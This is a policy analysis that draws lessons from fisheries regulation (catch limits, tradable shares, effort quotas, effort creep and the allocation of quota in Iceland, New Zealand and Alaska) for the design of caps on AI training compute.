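The effect of catch limits alone is hard to measure because officials usually impose them on stocks that are already depleted, so simply comparing limited and unlimited stocks makes limits look less effective than they are (Lawson and Smith 2023). *Regulating Biological Resources* (Frank and Oremus 2025) avoids this problem by comparing depleted stocks with other depleted stocks. Since 1996, US law has required officials to cut the catch when a stock falls below a scientific threshold, often half the target size, and to rebuild the stock within ten years where biology allows. The European Union had similar fisheries but no comparable rule until 2013.

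Between 1990 and 2016, American stocks under rebuilding plans grew by 52% relative to comparable European stocks. Frank and Oremus also compared American stocks that became depleted before and after the law changed, and found that the earlier ones kept declining while the later ones recovered. Catches and revenue fell at first but returned to their previous levels or higher. For at least 69% of the rebuilt stocks, total revenue, with later years discounted, was higher than in simulations without a plan.

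American officials enforce these limits mainly through permits, gear rules, closed areas and limits on days at sea, and only sometimes through individual quotas. The recovery is therefore much stronger evidence for the limits than for individual shares. It also depended on compliance. Stocks recovered more strongly where boats kept closer to their limits, and less strongly in New England, where boats often exceeded them.

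### What the shares do

Individual shares are mainly meant to end the race to fish, and the best evidence that they do comes from *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017). The study paired each of 39 American catch share fisheries with a similar fishery that did not adopt shares at the same time, and compared how the two spread their landings over the year, before and after the change. This removes the effects of anything that affected both fisheries, such as a rise in fuel prices, provided that the two would have changed in the same way without shares.

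Birkenbach reports in *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* that fisheries with shares took about a month longer, on average, to land 80% of the year's catch. Some seasons hardly changed because officials had already split them into several short openings. The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for cheaper species in places where crews fished for several kinds of fish. Birkenbach suggests that the crews caught the cheap fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones.

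A longer season can raise boat owners' income, because they can sell their catch fresh, and lower their costs, because they no longer need the fastest boat. In *Spillovers in Regional Fisheries Management* (2014), Cunningham, Bennear and Smith reviewed earlier work and called the evidence for such economic gains strong, while the biological gains were still in dispute. But part of the savings comes from boats leaving the fishery, and Birkenbach and colleagues note that these savings may not benefit the wider fishing community.

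Some of the gains do not depend on trading, because a guaranteed share removes the reason to race for fish even if its owner can never sell it. Norway gave boats in its coastal cod and similar fisheries individual quotas but tightly restricted their sale. Liu, Pincinato and colleagues (2024) compared two similar groups of boats that came under different rules, and found that the quotas raised productivity and the prices of some of the main species.

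There is good reason to expect individual shares to make fishing safer, because an owner with a guaranteed share can wait for a storm to pass, but these sources contain few numbers on safety. Birkenbach says the longer season may contribute to better safety, but the 2017 study did not measure accidents. Kelly Denit of NOAA, the American government's ocean agency, told the news site Mongabay that the agency's research had found "improvements in fishing safety" under catch shares.

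### Where the boats went

When a programme lets fewer boats catch the same fish, the owners of the idle boats may move them to another fishery. Cunningham and colleagues looked for this after 2010, when New England divided its limits on cod, flounder and other bottom-dwelling fish among its sectors, the groups of permit holders described earlier. Many of the New England boats already had permits to fish in the Mid-Atlantic, further south. Cunningham and colleagues used records of every landing from 2006 to 2011 to compare what these boats caught there with what local boats caught, before and after the change.

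Sector members who had stopped fishing their own New England quota landed about 1,300 pounds more Mid-Atlantic fish every four months than they would have if they had followed the local trend. Sector members as a whole earned about $5,050 more from Mid-Atlantic fish every four months. The evidence was patchy, though. Cunningham and colleagues ran 36 versions of the analysis, varying the species, the group of boats and the measure of catch, and many showed no effect. When they repeated the significant ones with a false start date of 2008, when nothing had happened, several still showed an effect, so something other than the sectors was probably responsible for those results.

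The clearest shift was into summer flounder and scup, which crews can catch with the same nets and sell to the same kinds of buyers as the New England fish. Cunningham and colleagues left clams out of the detailed analysis because New England boats were very unlikely to switch to them, since clamming requires special dredges and its own tradable quota.

The boats moved into waters that were already regulated. Most Mid-Atlantic fisheries had a total catch limit but no individual shares, so if the fleet was already catching the full limit, each fish a New England boat landed left one fewer for local boats. This cost local fishermen money, but the limit still protected the stock. Without a limit, the extra boats could have increased the total catch. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that surplus boats might go to unregulated parts of the high seas or be sold to countries with looser rules, but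 they did not test this.

Cutting a catch limit can also push fishing elsewhere. Frank and Oremus found that when American stocks went into rebuilding, boats turned to healthy stocks of similar fish in the same region. Americans kept eating about as much fish as before, and imports rose, so some of the fishing that the law prevented at home may have moved to other countries' waters.

Alaska has tried to prevent this with "sideboard" limits. If a group of boats gets guaranteed shares in one fishery, the regional council may restrict the group's catch in other fisheries to the proportion it took in earlier years. The Mid-Atlantic council knew the New England programme was coming and decided not to set such limits.

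### What would change for a compute cap

If compute behaved like fish in this respect, a cap that wasn't divided into individual shares could start a race like the one that led halibut crews to sail in bad weather. Suppose a government allowed 10²⁸ FLOP of frontier training a year, first come, first served, and that one H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. About 630,000 chips running all year would use up the allowance. If developers used 2.5 million chips, it would be gone in about three months. Each developer would have a reason to build a larger cluster and start training in January, even if it wasn't ready, because delaying the start for safety tests could mean losing part of the allowance to competitors.

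The waste would probably be smaller than in a fishery, because chips that had finished training could serve customers for the rest of the year. If the cap applied to the number of chips that companies own, they would rush to buy chips only until the country reached the cap, whereas a yearly allowance would start a new race every January.

Christoph's permits and Plan A's auctions avoid this problem because each permit has an owner before anyone uses it. Limits on each model also avoid it because there is no shared total to use up. The problem would arise if countries agreed on national totals and a government then failed to divide its total among its companies.

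Guaranteed permits would remove the need to rush for a share of a common limit, but developers would still hurry to beat their competitors, which is the kind of hurry that worries people who want to slow AI development. A halibut is worth about as much in October as in March, so an owner with a guaranteed catch loses little by waiting. An AI company that releases a model six months after its rivals may lose customers and investors, even if its permits are safe.

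Trading would make capped compute more productive by moving permits to the developers who expect to earn the most from them. It would not lower total compute, and it might make the same total more dangerous. A 200-tonne catch has the same effect on a fish stock whichever boat lands it. But ten developers holding permits for 10²⁷ FLOP each could sell them all to one company, which could then train a single model with 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the limit Aguirre proposes for any model. A regulator who wanted the benefits of trading would therefore also need a limit on each model, or something like Christoph's multiplier for risk.

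The fishing evidence contains one argument for tradable permits. Isaksen and Richter found that quotas prevented more collapses when owners could sell them. One likely reason is that a share that can be sold gains value as the stock grows, so its owner has a reason to protect the fish. This doesn't carry over to compute, because unused compute does not multiply. The countries that allowed sales may also have managed their fisheries better. Neither explanation is evidence that making compute permits tradable would make AI safer.

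The evidence on displaced fishing is most relevant to a cap that covers only some countries. The Mid-Atlantic had its own catch limits when the New England boats arrived, but a country outside a compute agreement might have no limit, so compute that moved there would add to the world's total. Compute could also move more easily than fishing can. A fishing boat needs a permit, the right nets and a buyer in the new place, while a developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre. However, the largest training runs need huge clusters, which take time, money and electricity to build, so the biggest developers might not find enough capacity abroad at first.

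Governments could borrow Alaska's remedy and restrict how much compute their own companies use abroad, perhaps to the proportion they used there before the cap. This would not stop a foreign developer from buying the chips that those companies were no longer allowed to use.

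## What happens when boats or days at sea are limited instead of catch?

A fishing quota limits what a fishery produces. Compute is an input to AI development, as boats, fuel and days at sea are to fishing, so a compute cap would limit an input and leave the result open. Its closest fishing precedent is therefore a limit on boats or fishing days. The comparison by Melnychuk and colleagues showed that such limits have a worse record than catch limits. One reason is that they restrain the catch only while each boat catches about as much per day as it did when officials set the limit, and boats keep improving.

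### A fixed number of boats

Under licence limitation, a government issues a fixed number of fishing licences and turns newcomers away. Canada did this in 1969 for salmon off British Columbia. *Troubling the License* (2020), an article published by NiCHE, a network of Canadian environmental historians, reports that boats that had landed at least 10,000 pounds of pink or chum salmon in the 1967 or 1968 season received "Class A" licences, 5,870 in all. Boats with smaller catches received "Class B" licences, which ended when the boat retired, so that less productive boats would gradually leave the fleet.

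The salmon still belonged to whoever caught them first, so many Class A owners replaced their boats with bigger ones. Officials then ruled that a new boat could have no more tonnage than the one it replaced. Owners responded by buying several small boats and replacing them with one large boat of the same total tonnage. They also bought better engines and electronics, which the tonnage rule did not cover. Economists call this capital stuffing. The fleet ended up with fewer boats but could catch more fish.

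CFEC, the agency that runs Alaska's similar licence system, reports that crises in the salmon market and the salmon stocks hit British Columbia in the early 1990s and did lasting damage to the fishery's prospects. Canada's federal government responded in part with another restructuring of the fleet, the Mifflin Plan of 1996. Licensing was not the only cause, since the market failed as well, but 27 years of licence limits had not produced a fleet that matched the province's salmon stocks.

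If a compute cap only counted chips, developers would respond the same way, by replacing old chips with faster ones. Most of the proposals avoid this by counting H100-equivalents or FLOP. Those units still leave out better software, which accounts for much of the improvement in AI.

### Fishing days in the Faroe Islands

An effort quota limits the time that boats spend fishing. The Faroe Islands, a self-governing Danish territory, have used one since June 1996, after a brief trial of ITQs. Parliament sets the number of fishing days each season, and owners can trade their days only within their own group of vessels, according to the trade magazine World Fishing.

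A sensible reason for limiting days was that cod, haddock and saithe live in the same waters, so a crew cannot easily catch one without the others. Under a days system, the crew can keep everything it catches. *Effort regulation of the demersal fisheries at the Faroe Islands* (2007), a ten-year appraisal, describes a further hope that boats would go after whichever species was plentiful and the scarce ones would recover. The original number of days was meant to produce a fishing mortality of 0.45 for each species, meaning boats would catch roughly a third of the fish each year, allowing for natural deaths.

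The system worked well for some years, but then the stocks declined. ICSF's *Faroe Islands / Management*, from a non-profit that supports fishing communities, reports that the government cut the days allotted to the largest vessel groups by about 30% from their 1996–97 level, but that nobody had established how much more efficient the boats had become. Growth in catching power of 3% a year would cancel a 30% cut in about 12 years.

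By 2016 the limit no longer restrained fishing. ICES, the scientific body that advises governments on Atlantic fish stocks, found that longliners, the main fleet catching cod, were using only about half of their allocated days (ICES 2016). Cod and haddock were both near the level below which scientists expect a stock to have trouble reproducing. ICES also found no apparent relationship between the number of days fished and the share of the cod that boats caught, so a tighter limit might not have had a predictable effect. *The Faroese Effort Quota Management System*, a legal and policy analysis, concluded that the permits had failed to restrain the fleet's capacity and that the fleet was doing badly financially.

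The Faroese case is weaker evidence about improving boats than it first appears, because a limit twice as high as the fleet's use would fail even if technology didn't improve. The sea was also changing, and ICSF mentions deaths of seabirds, especially puffins, as a sign of this. The more direct warning for a compute cap is that a legislature under industry pressure can set a limit so high that nobody reaches it.

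### Selling fishing days in the Pacific

The most lucrative effort quota covers tuna in the western Pacific. Eight countries, the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), control the waters where boats catch much of the world's tuna for canning. The members are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. Their Vessel Day Scheme applies to purse seiners, large boats that close a net around a whole school of fish.

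PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) contains the current rules. Each year the members agree on a total number of fishing days and divide them using a secret formula. Each country then sells its days, mostly to foreign fleets. Countries may transfer days to one another, but cannot save unused days for the next year. A country that overshoots by fewer than 100 days loses the same number the following year, and one that overshoots by 100 or more loses 120% of its entire overshoot.

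The members also agree on a minimum price. Tuna swim through all eight countries' waters, and without a minimum a fleet could ask each country to undercut the others. The minimum was US$8,000 a day for 2015 and 2016, with fewer than 45,000 days for sale in each year, according to Saving Seafood, an industry news site. Many fleets paid more. The American fleet's price was to rise from $9,380 to $12,600 a day.

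The eight members' access fees, including equivalent benefits such as aid, rose from $71 million in 2007, before the scheme, to $91 million in 2009 and $218 million in 2013 (Devpolicy Blog, 2015). Across the larger Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency, which includes the eight, fees from foreign boats rose from about $114 million in 2009 to $554 million in 2018, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2021). They were still around $500 million a year in 2025, according to *Forum Leaders Updated On Pacific Fisheries And Security Cooperation To Protect Tuna* on the news site Scoop. Some of the early rise came from high tuna prices between 2012 and 2015 rather than from the scheme.

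Selling days also protects the seller from bad fishing years. The Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026) shows that the tuna catch in the country's waters fell by 56% in 2024, from about 590,000 tonnes to 260,000, and the value of the catch fell from $1,143 million to $444 million. Licence revenue fell by only 2%, to 210 million Australian dollars, because the fleets had paid for days, not fish. The government received about 30% of the value of the catch in 2024, up from 13% the year before. This stability matters because Kiribati has drawn most of its public revenue from fishing licences since about 2014, though that share has been falling. A government that auctioned compute permits would likewise collect the money whether or not the resulting models made a profit, at least until the next auction.

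Talks between Kiribati and the European Union stalled in 2017 over whether the scheme should apply to European boats. The two sides did not reach a new agreement until 2023, when the EU accepted payment by the day.

What counts as a fishing day is also open to dispute. Any day that a licensed boat spends in a member's waters outside port counts, unless its operator shows that it was not fishing. Bad weather, a breakdown, a net repair or transit through the zone can excuse a day. A boat in transit has to lower its boom, tie down its helicopter and keep a straight course at a steady speed. The rules are unclear about the rafts that crews set adrift to attract tuna. One article defines placing or recovering a raft as fishing, but a schedule allows a day spent on that work to count as a non-fishing day if no fishing takes place.

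How a fishing day is defined affects the size of the limit. Across the western and central Pacific purse seine fishery, including nearly every day at sea would have raised the number of fishing days counted since 2010 by about 32% on average. Narrower changes to the definition would have raised it by 2–6%.

The PNA's rules allow for boats getting better at catching fish. A boat under 50 metres long uses up half a permitted day for each day it fishes, one between 50 and 80 metres uses a full day, and a longer one uses a day and a half. The members must also hear a report each year on effort creep, the growth in catch per unit of permitted effort, and act if it threatens the fishery. Monitoring has found no upward trend in how many times a day crews set their nets, but this measures only part of effort creep, because rafts now carry satellite trackers and sonar that show crews where the fish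 are before they sail there.

### How quickly boats improve

Fisheries scientists write the catch as

C = qED,

where E is fishing effort, D is the density of fish, and q is catchability, the fraction of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, defines effort creep as a rise in q that the data do not record. It comes from many small gains. In an Australian prawn fishery, satellite positioning alone raised a boat's fishing power by 4%. With a plotter that draws the boat's position on a chart, the gain over boats without either device was 7% in the first year and 12% by the third, as skippers learned to use it.

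Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly collected 51 estimates of the yearly rate in 2019. Most were between 2% and 4%, and Hoyle reproduces the formula that they fitted:

creep in % a year = 13.8 × (years studied)^(−0.511).

The formula gives about 4.3% for a ten-year study, 2.6% for 26 years and 1.3% for a century. Palomares and Pauly suggested that short studies produce high figures because scientists tend to publish them when an effective new device has just arrived. But the low figures for long periods may be the misleading ones, because, according to Hoyle, long studies often miss equipment that owners add to existing boats and what skippers learn.

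*A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* puts creep at 3.5% a year on average, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones. But improvement is not inevitable. Hoyle cites a study that found Dutch herring fishing barely changed for more than 300 years because the law forbade change.

Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, work out what a regulator has to do. If the goal is to remove a fixed fraction F of the stock, the permitted effort has to be

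E = F ÷ q,

so it must fall as fast as catchability rises. They then simulated the world's fisheries with catchability growing by 5% a year. Under weak regulation, catches and profits stayed high until the middle of the century while the fish disappeared underneath them. By 2100 less than 3% of the original weight of fish remained. This happened even though the simulated officials adjusted their effort targets perfectly every year. Better technology made overfishing more profitable, so the same enforcement deterred less of it. Scherrer and Galbraith call this a "Red Queen race", in which regulators have to keep improving just to stay where they are.

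### The arithmetic for compute

The AI counterpart of catchability is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models is a doubling about every eight months, or nearly threefold a year. Both figures predate the models of 2025 and 2026, and the pace may have changed since.

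If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a fixed cap permits gᵗ times as much after t years.

| Growth in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year (fishing) | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| 5% a year (fishing, high estimate) | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.63 |
| 2.5-fold a year (AI) | 2.5 | 16 | about 10,000 |
| Threefold a year (AI) | 3 | 27 | about 59,000 |

The table shows that after three years, a developer at the cap could train a model that would have needed 27 times the cap at the start. A model with 27 times the effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) is not 27 times as capable, however. The ten-year figures for AI are not forecasts, since such a rate may not last. A fishing regulator who ignores effort creep for a decade has a limit about 30% too loose, while an AI regulator who did the same would be further off than that within four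 months.

Falling chip prices let a developer buy more FLOP for the same money, so they would loosen a cap on spending but not a cap counted in FLOP. A cap on electricity, like the power allowances that Bornstein and Bedi propose, loosens whenever chips need less power per FLOP or algorithms improve, unless officials lower it to match.

A fixed cap would still slow AI down. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Algorithms also improved 2.5-fold a year, so effective compute grew about elevenfold a year. If compute were frozen, only the 2.5-fold gain would remain, and it might shrink too, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo's suggestion that companies spend only a fifth of their compute on research would act directly on the rate of algorithmic progress.

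To hold capability constant, a cap would have to follow Scherrer and Galbraith's formula and fall by the factor g every year. Anthony Aguirre has proposed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run. If g is 3, that limit would have to drop to about 4 × 10²⁵ after three years. At either AI rate in the table, it would fall below 10²⁵ in four to five years. Above that level, the European Union already requires developers to notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A run at the original limit would take about 230,000 H100s for 100 days. A run at 10²⁵ would take about 2,300 for the same period, a number that is much easier to hide and within reach of many more organisations.

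Officials would also need to know g, the rate at which efficiency grows, and errors in their estimate would compound. If they cut the cap 2.5-fold a year while efficiency tripled each year, the cap would be 1.7 times too loose after three years. Companies would also have to accept losing at least 60% of their permitted compute every year, whereas a 30% cut in the Faroes was spread over many years.

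Disputes over what counts as a day at sea have a parallel in AI, where there is no agreed way to measure training compute. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Under the narrower definition, a developer could move work into uncounted stages, much as a captain might log a day of searching for tuna as a day of bad weather.

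### Would a limit on capability do better?

A catch limit of 10,000 tonnes lets a fleet land the same weight of fish even if its boats improve. The AI counterpart would be a limit on what models can do, as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed. Such a limit would remove the need to estimate g.

Even in fisheries, though, creep distorts the measurements. Scientists often judge the size of a stock by how much boats catch per day or per trap, so better gear can make a shrinking stock look healthy. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* (Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues, 2022) corrects for this using test fishing with old and modern traps. Lobster numbers had fallen by 92% between 1928 and 2019, while the uncorrected records showed a fall of 70%. A manager relying on those records would have believed that there were almost four times as many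 lobsters, relative to 1928, as there really were, and a catch limit based on them would have been too high.

A capability limit would depend even more on its measurements. Officials can weigh a fish on the dock, but they can judge a model only by the tests they think to run. Test scores can also jump. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer, but this explanation does not help a regulator much when the dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, which takes far less compute than the original training, so a model that passes a test in March may exceed the limit by June. Jared Kaplan's warning that developers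 could game a perplexity limit applies to most single measures.

A developer can also estimate a model's compute before training starts, whereas officials can test its capability only once the model exists, when someone could already steal it or use it inside the company. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* therefore recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer examination, with a way to update the threshold. Officials would then test the models above the threshold and use the results to decide which ones to allow. They would still have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, or models too capable to allow would start to appear below it and go untested.

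## Who received the first quotas, and who objected?

In most fisheries with quotas, the government gave the first ones to boat owners based on their past catches, a practice known as grandfathering. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2010), in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, call this by far the most common way of assigning fishing rights. They knew of only four cases in which a government had relied on auctions, and none in which it had given every fisherman an equal share.

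### Quota for past catches

In 1984 Iceland divided its allowed catch of cod and other bottom-dwelling fish among boats according to what each had caught over the previous three years. Parliament passed this as a temporary measure and renewed it several times, until a 1990 law made the shares indefinite and freely tradable. Decades later, owners could therefore sell shares that were based on their boats' catches in the early 1980s.

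New Zealand based its first quotas on catches from 1982 to 1984. Owners could choose their best two of the three years, and received the average. Fewer people qualified because in 1983 the government had refused new permits to part-timers, who earned little from fishing or earned most of their income elsewhere. Well over a thousand people lost the right to fish commercially. Many were Māori who fished for part of the year and farmed or took wage work for the rest. *Fishing Quota Markets* (Newell, Sanchirico and Kerr) describes the scheme, which began in 1986, as the largest ITQ system in the world.

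In Alaska, the first halibut quotas went to people who had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut or sablefish in 1988, 1989 or 1990, according to the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations. If someone had leased the boat from its owner, the landings counted for that person and not for the owner. The amount of quota depended on a person's halibut landings in their best five years between 1984 and 1990. An owner who landed 20,000 pounds in each of five years and nothing in the other two got credit for 100,000 pounds. A deckhand who worked on that boat every year it fished got no quota, but could buy some later with enough experience at sea.

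FAO counts an average of 3,275 halibut boat owners a year from 1984 to 1990, about 70% of whom also landed other species. Roughly 4,800 people and companies received halibut quota, more than fished in a typical year, because one landing in three seasons was enough to qualify. The first allocation therefore went to many owners, including some for whom halibut was a sideline.

Fish processors got nothing either, although the race to fish had led them to build plants that could handle a year's catch in a few days. Macinko (2005), in *In Search of Transition, Community, and a New Federalism*, reports that the official analysis of the Alaskan scheme suggested processors who could not adapt to a longer season might "cease processing sablefish". Processors responded by organising, and when Alaska divided its Bering Sea crab in 2005 they secured guaranteed shares of the deliveries. Macinko traces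 those guarantees to the careless remark in the earlier analysis.

In 1996 the US Senate responded to complaints from some fishing states by imposing a moratorium on new ITQ schemes, according to *A New Approach to Managing Fisheries* in Issues in Science and Technology.

### Fishing for history

If vessel owners expect quotas to be based on past catch, they have a reason to catch more before quotas arrive. Bromley (2002), an economist at the University of Wisconsin, told American legislators in *Testimony Before the House Subcommittee on Fisheries Conservation, Wildlife and Oceans* that much of the "excessive entry" in fisheries might come from people who wanted a catch record more than the fish. He said the promise of quotas was causing the overcrowding that was then used to justify them.

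Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, modelled a firm that is not yet regulated but expects a market in rights. Under a traditional grandfathering rule, the firm extracts more than it would if no market were coming. They propose "Reverse-Grandfathering" as an alternative, which reverses the reward for heavy use.

There is some evidence that firms do this. Brandt (2003), in *A Tale of Two Clams*, compared the surf clam and ocean quahog fisheries, which shared America's first quota scheme. The two are similar, but only the surf clam firms had anticipated the scheme. Their productivity fell during the years of negotiation, while productivity in the quahog fishery did not. Writing for the Cato Institute, Brandt warned that comparing a quota scheme with the years just before it makes the scheme look better than it was, because the prospect of quotas had already distorted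 those years. Two fisheries are a small sample, however, and they may have differed in other ways.

The obvious remedy is to count only catches from before anyone expected quotas. Alaska came close to this by counting no catches after 1990, but its scheme did not begin until 1995. The Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission reports that some people who owned boats or held permits during the gap received no quota, and thought their fishing in those years should have counted. Opponents sued, and in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996) a federal appeals court upheld the scheme, including the decision to favour boat owners over crew, but thought so long a gap came close to being unreasonable. Officials have to choose between an old record that leaves out recent entrants and a recent one that firms can inflate.

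### The Māori claims

Objectors in New Zealand argued that the government had given away something it did not own. Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and its English text guaranteed Māori the "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their fisheries. A clause in the Fisheries Act of 1983 also stated that nothing in the Act affected Māori fishing rights, but for years neither provision had much practical force.

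That changed in August 1986, two months before the quota scheme started. A court acquitted Tom Te Weehi, a Māori man charged with taking undersized pāua (abalone), because he had been exercising a customary right that Parliament had never abolished. The tribes of Muriwhenua, in the far north, had also taken a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, a commission of inquiry into breaches of the treaty. The tribunal heard evidence that their ancestors had fished well offshore and traded the catch. In 1988 it concluded that the quota system conflicted with the treaty, because the government had turned fishing rights into private property and given others what it had promised to Māori.

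Without waiting for the report, tribes went to the High Court in late 1987. The court ordered the government to stop bringing more species into the quota system while the claims were unresolved, so ministers could not complete the reform without a deal with the tribes.

The first deal was the Māori Fisheries Act of 1989. The government agreed to transfer 10% of the existing quota to a Māori commission over four years, along with NZ$10 million. It had already given most of the quota to companies, so it first had to obtain shares to transfer.

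The permanent settlement came in 1992, when Sealord, one of the country's largest fishing companies, was up for sale. The government paid NZ$150 million so that Māori could buy half of the company in a joint venture with the investment company Brierley. The government also promised Māori 20% of the quota for every species later added to the system, and separate rules to protect customary, non-commercial fishing. In exchange, Māori gave up all present and future commercial fishing claims, and Parliament repealed the clause that the court cases had relied on.

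Many Māori objected to the exchange. The settlement bound even tribes that had not signed it. A group of objectors complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In *Mahuika v. New Zealand* (2000), the committee found that the government had consulted widely enough and that the settlement did not violate the complainants' right to their own culture. It took a further law, in 2004, to share the assets among the tribes. Tribal bodies and a jointly owned company hold most of those assets today.

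New Zealand's government gave quota away free in 1986, then spent NZ$150 million in 1992 on a company that held some of it. The settlement did not require confiscating anyone's quota, because a willing seller happened to appear at the right time.

### Two Icelandic fishermen and the United Nations

Iceland had no earlier people with a treaty, and the objection came from citizens who had come to fishing too late to qualify. The 1990 law declares the fish stocks the common property of the nation, yet only boat owners with the right fishing history had quota. In December 1998 the Supreme Court ruled for Valdimar Jóhannesson, whom the ministry had refused a fishing permit because he had not owned a suitable boat in the 1980s. The court held that permanently tying permits to that period violated the constitution's guarantees of equality and freedom to work.

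Parliament responded by opening permits to anyone with a seaworthy boat. A permit without quota allowed very little fishing, though, and people began to challenge the rest of the system. The crew of the *Vatneyri* deliberately fished without quota, and a local court acquitted those responsible. In April 2000 the Supreme Court reversed the acquittal and accepted quotas based on catch history as a lawful way to protect the stocks.

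Erlingur Haraldsson and Örn Sveinsson had fished since they were young. They bought a boat with a permit but no quota, and had to lease quota from other owners at prices they could not keep paying. In September 2001 they wrote to the ministry that they would fish without quota, then landed about five tonnes of cod. A court fined each of them a million krónur, with three months in prison if they did not pay, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2003.

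They took their case to the UN Human Rights Committee, which ruled in their favour in October 2007 by twelve votes to six. The majority accepted that grandfathering had been reasonable in 1984, when it was temporary, but objected to the rules in force from 1990. Under those rules, an owner who stopped fishing could sell or lease his quota instead of returning it to the state to be reallocated on fair terms. The majority found that Iceland had not justified giving the original holders a permanent privilege in public property. The committee did not condemn quota systems in general. The dissenters thought that the benefits of a secure and tradable system outweighed the disadvantage to newcomers.

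The committee asked Iceland to compensate the men and review its fisheries system. An Icelandic commentator told Inter Press Service that if the Supreme Court reopened the case and acquitted them, the quota system would be "in chaos". The court refused to reopen it in May 2008. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up Jurisprudence* (2008), the government argued that paying the two men would prompt a run of similar claims and amount to admitting that anyone who buys a licensed boat is entitled to quota. Taking quota back might also require the treasury to compensate its holders, although the government noted that the law described quota as neither ownership nor an irrevocable right.

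The committee's members disagreed about what they had asked for. Ivan Shearer, who was following up on the case, told a meeting in July 2008 that the committee had called for radical changes. Michael O'Flaherty replied that it had only requested a review and had not specified how large the reform should be. In February 2009, after Iceland's banks had collapsed and its coalition had fallen, the fisheries minister asked for more time.

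The Icelandic Human Rights Centre reports that the committee closed the case in June 2012, telling the government it had responded satisfactorily. The Icelandic Government described the verdict as "partly satisfactory". That same week, quota owners called a protest outside Parliament against a new law that raised their quota fees. The government never gave Haraldsson and Sveinsson compensation or a share of their own.

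### Free quota or public sale?

These disputes concern productivity as well as fairness. Anderson and colleagues argue that giving quota to existing fishermen makes the fishery more productive in the long run. In their view, fishermen increase resource rent by exploring new grounds, improving their methods and finding better markets, so the state cannot collect that rent without consequences. Fishermen mostly have to pay for this work from their own profits, because lenders find it hard to judge a small fishing firm's risky idea.

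Their model starts with a company whose wealth is V + w, where V is the value of its future fishing profits and w is everything else it owns. If it has to buy its right at auction for a price A, its wealth drops to V + w − A. Strong competition pushes A close to V, leaving little more than w. Lenders charge a poorer company more. The company keeps investing in better methods until

m(i, W) = g(i) × π ÷ r,

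where m is the cost of one more unit of investment for a company with wealth W that has already invested i, g is the improvement in productivity which that unit brings, π is the yearly profit that the improvement multiplies, and r is the discount rate. Lower wealth raises the left side, so the company stops investing sooner. The effect is strongest for small, specialised firms, and Anderson and colleagues warn that auctions would therefore favour large ones.

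They acknowledge that testing this would require data they lack, from similar fisheries with different first allocations, so they offer cases instead. In New Zealand's abalone fishery, the price of quota rose from about NZ$33,000 a tonne in 1988 to NZ$320,000 in 1993 as divers invested in boats, marketing and farming. In the Chignik salmon fishery in Alaska, between 77 and 87 of the 100 permit holders formed a cooperative in 2002, sent out only about a quarter of their boats, and raised the value of their rights by at least 25%. Both cases are good evidence that secure rights encourage investment, but weak evidence on whether the rights have to be free, since divers who had bought permanent shares at auction would have had the same reason to improve the fishery.

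The argument also applies only to the first generation. When a grandfathered owner retires and sells, the buyer pays close to V and is about as financially stretched as an auction winner would have been, but the money goes to the retiring owner instead of the public. Macinko makes the same complaint from the newcomers' side. The price of permanent rights includes the value of every future catch, so each later generation faces a higher cost of entry.

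Macinko and Bromley (2004), in *Property and Fisheries for the Twenty-First Century*, reject the premise that quotas work because they are private property. They imagine two quota holders, Smith and Jones. Smith cannot sue Jones for catching Smith's fish, because no particular fish are Smith's, and cannot order Jones out of a favourite spot. They don't race each other for fish because each has an assigned catch. Leasing supports this view, because a skipper who leases quota for one season has no more reason to race than an owner. Macinko and Bromley conclude that if private owners can lease quota to fishermen without bringing back the race, so can the public.

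They seem to be right about ending the race. Their argument is less complete on investment, because a skipper with a one-year lease gains little from leaving fish in the water for later years. Bromley's proposal partly solves this problem. Companies would bid a royalty on each fish landed, for permits lasting two to ten years, and officials could reserve part of the catch for small firms or particular places and limit how much anyone held. Macinko suggests a maximum term of 15 years. Anderson's model compares grandfathering only with a single upfront auction. Under a royalty, companies would pay no lump sum at the start, which avoids most of the damage to their wealth in that model. A royalty would still reduce the reward for improvement, since the state would take part of the gain.

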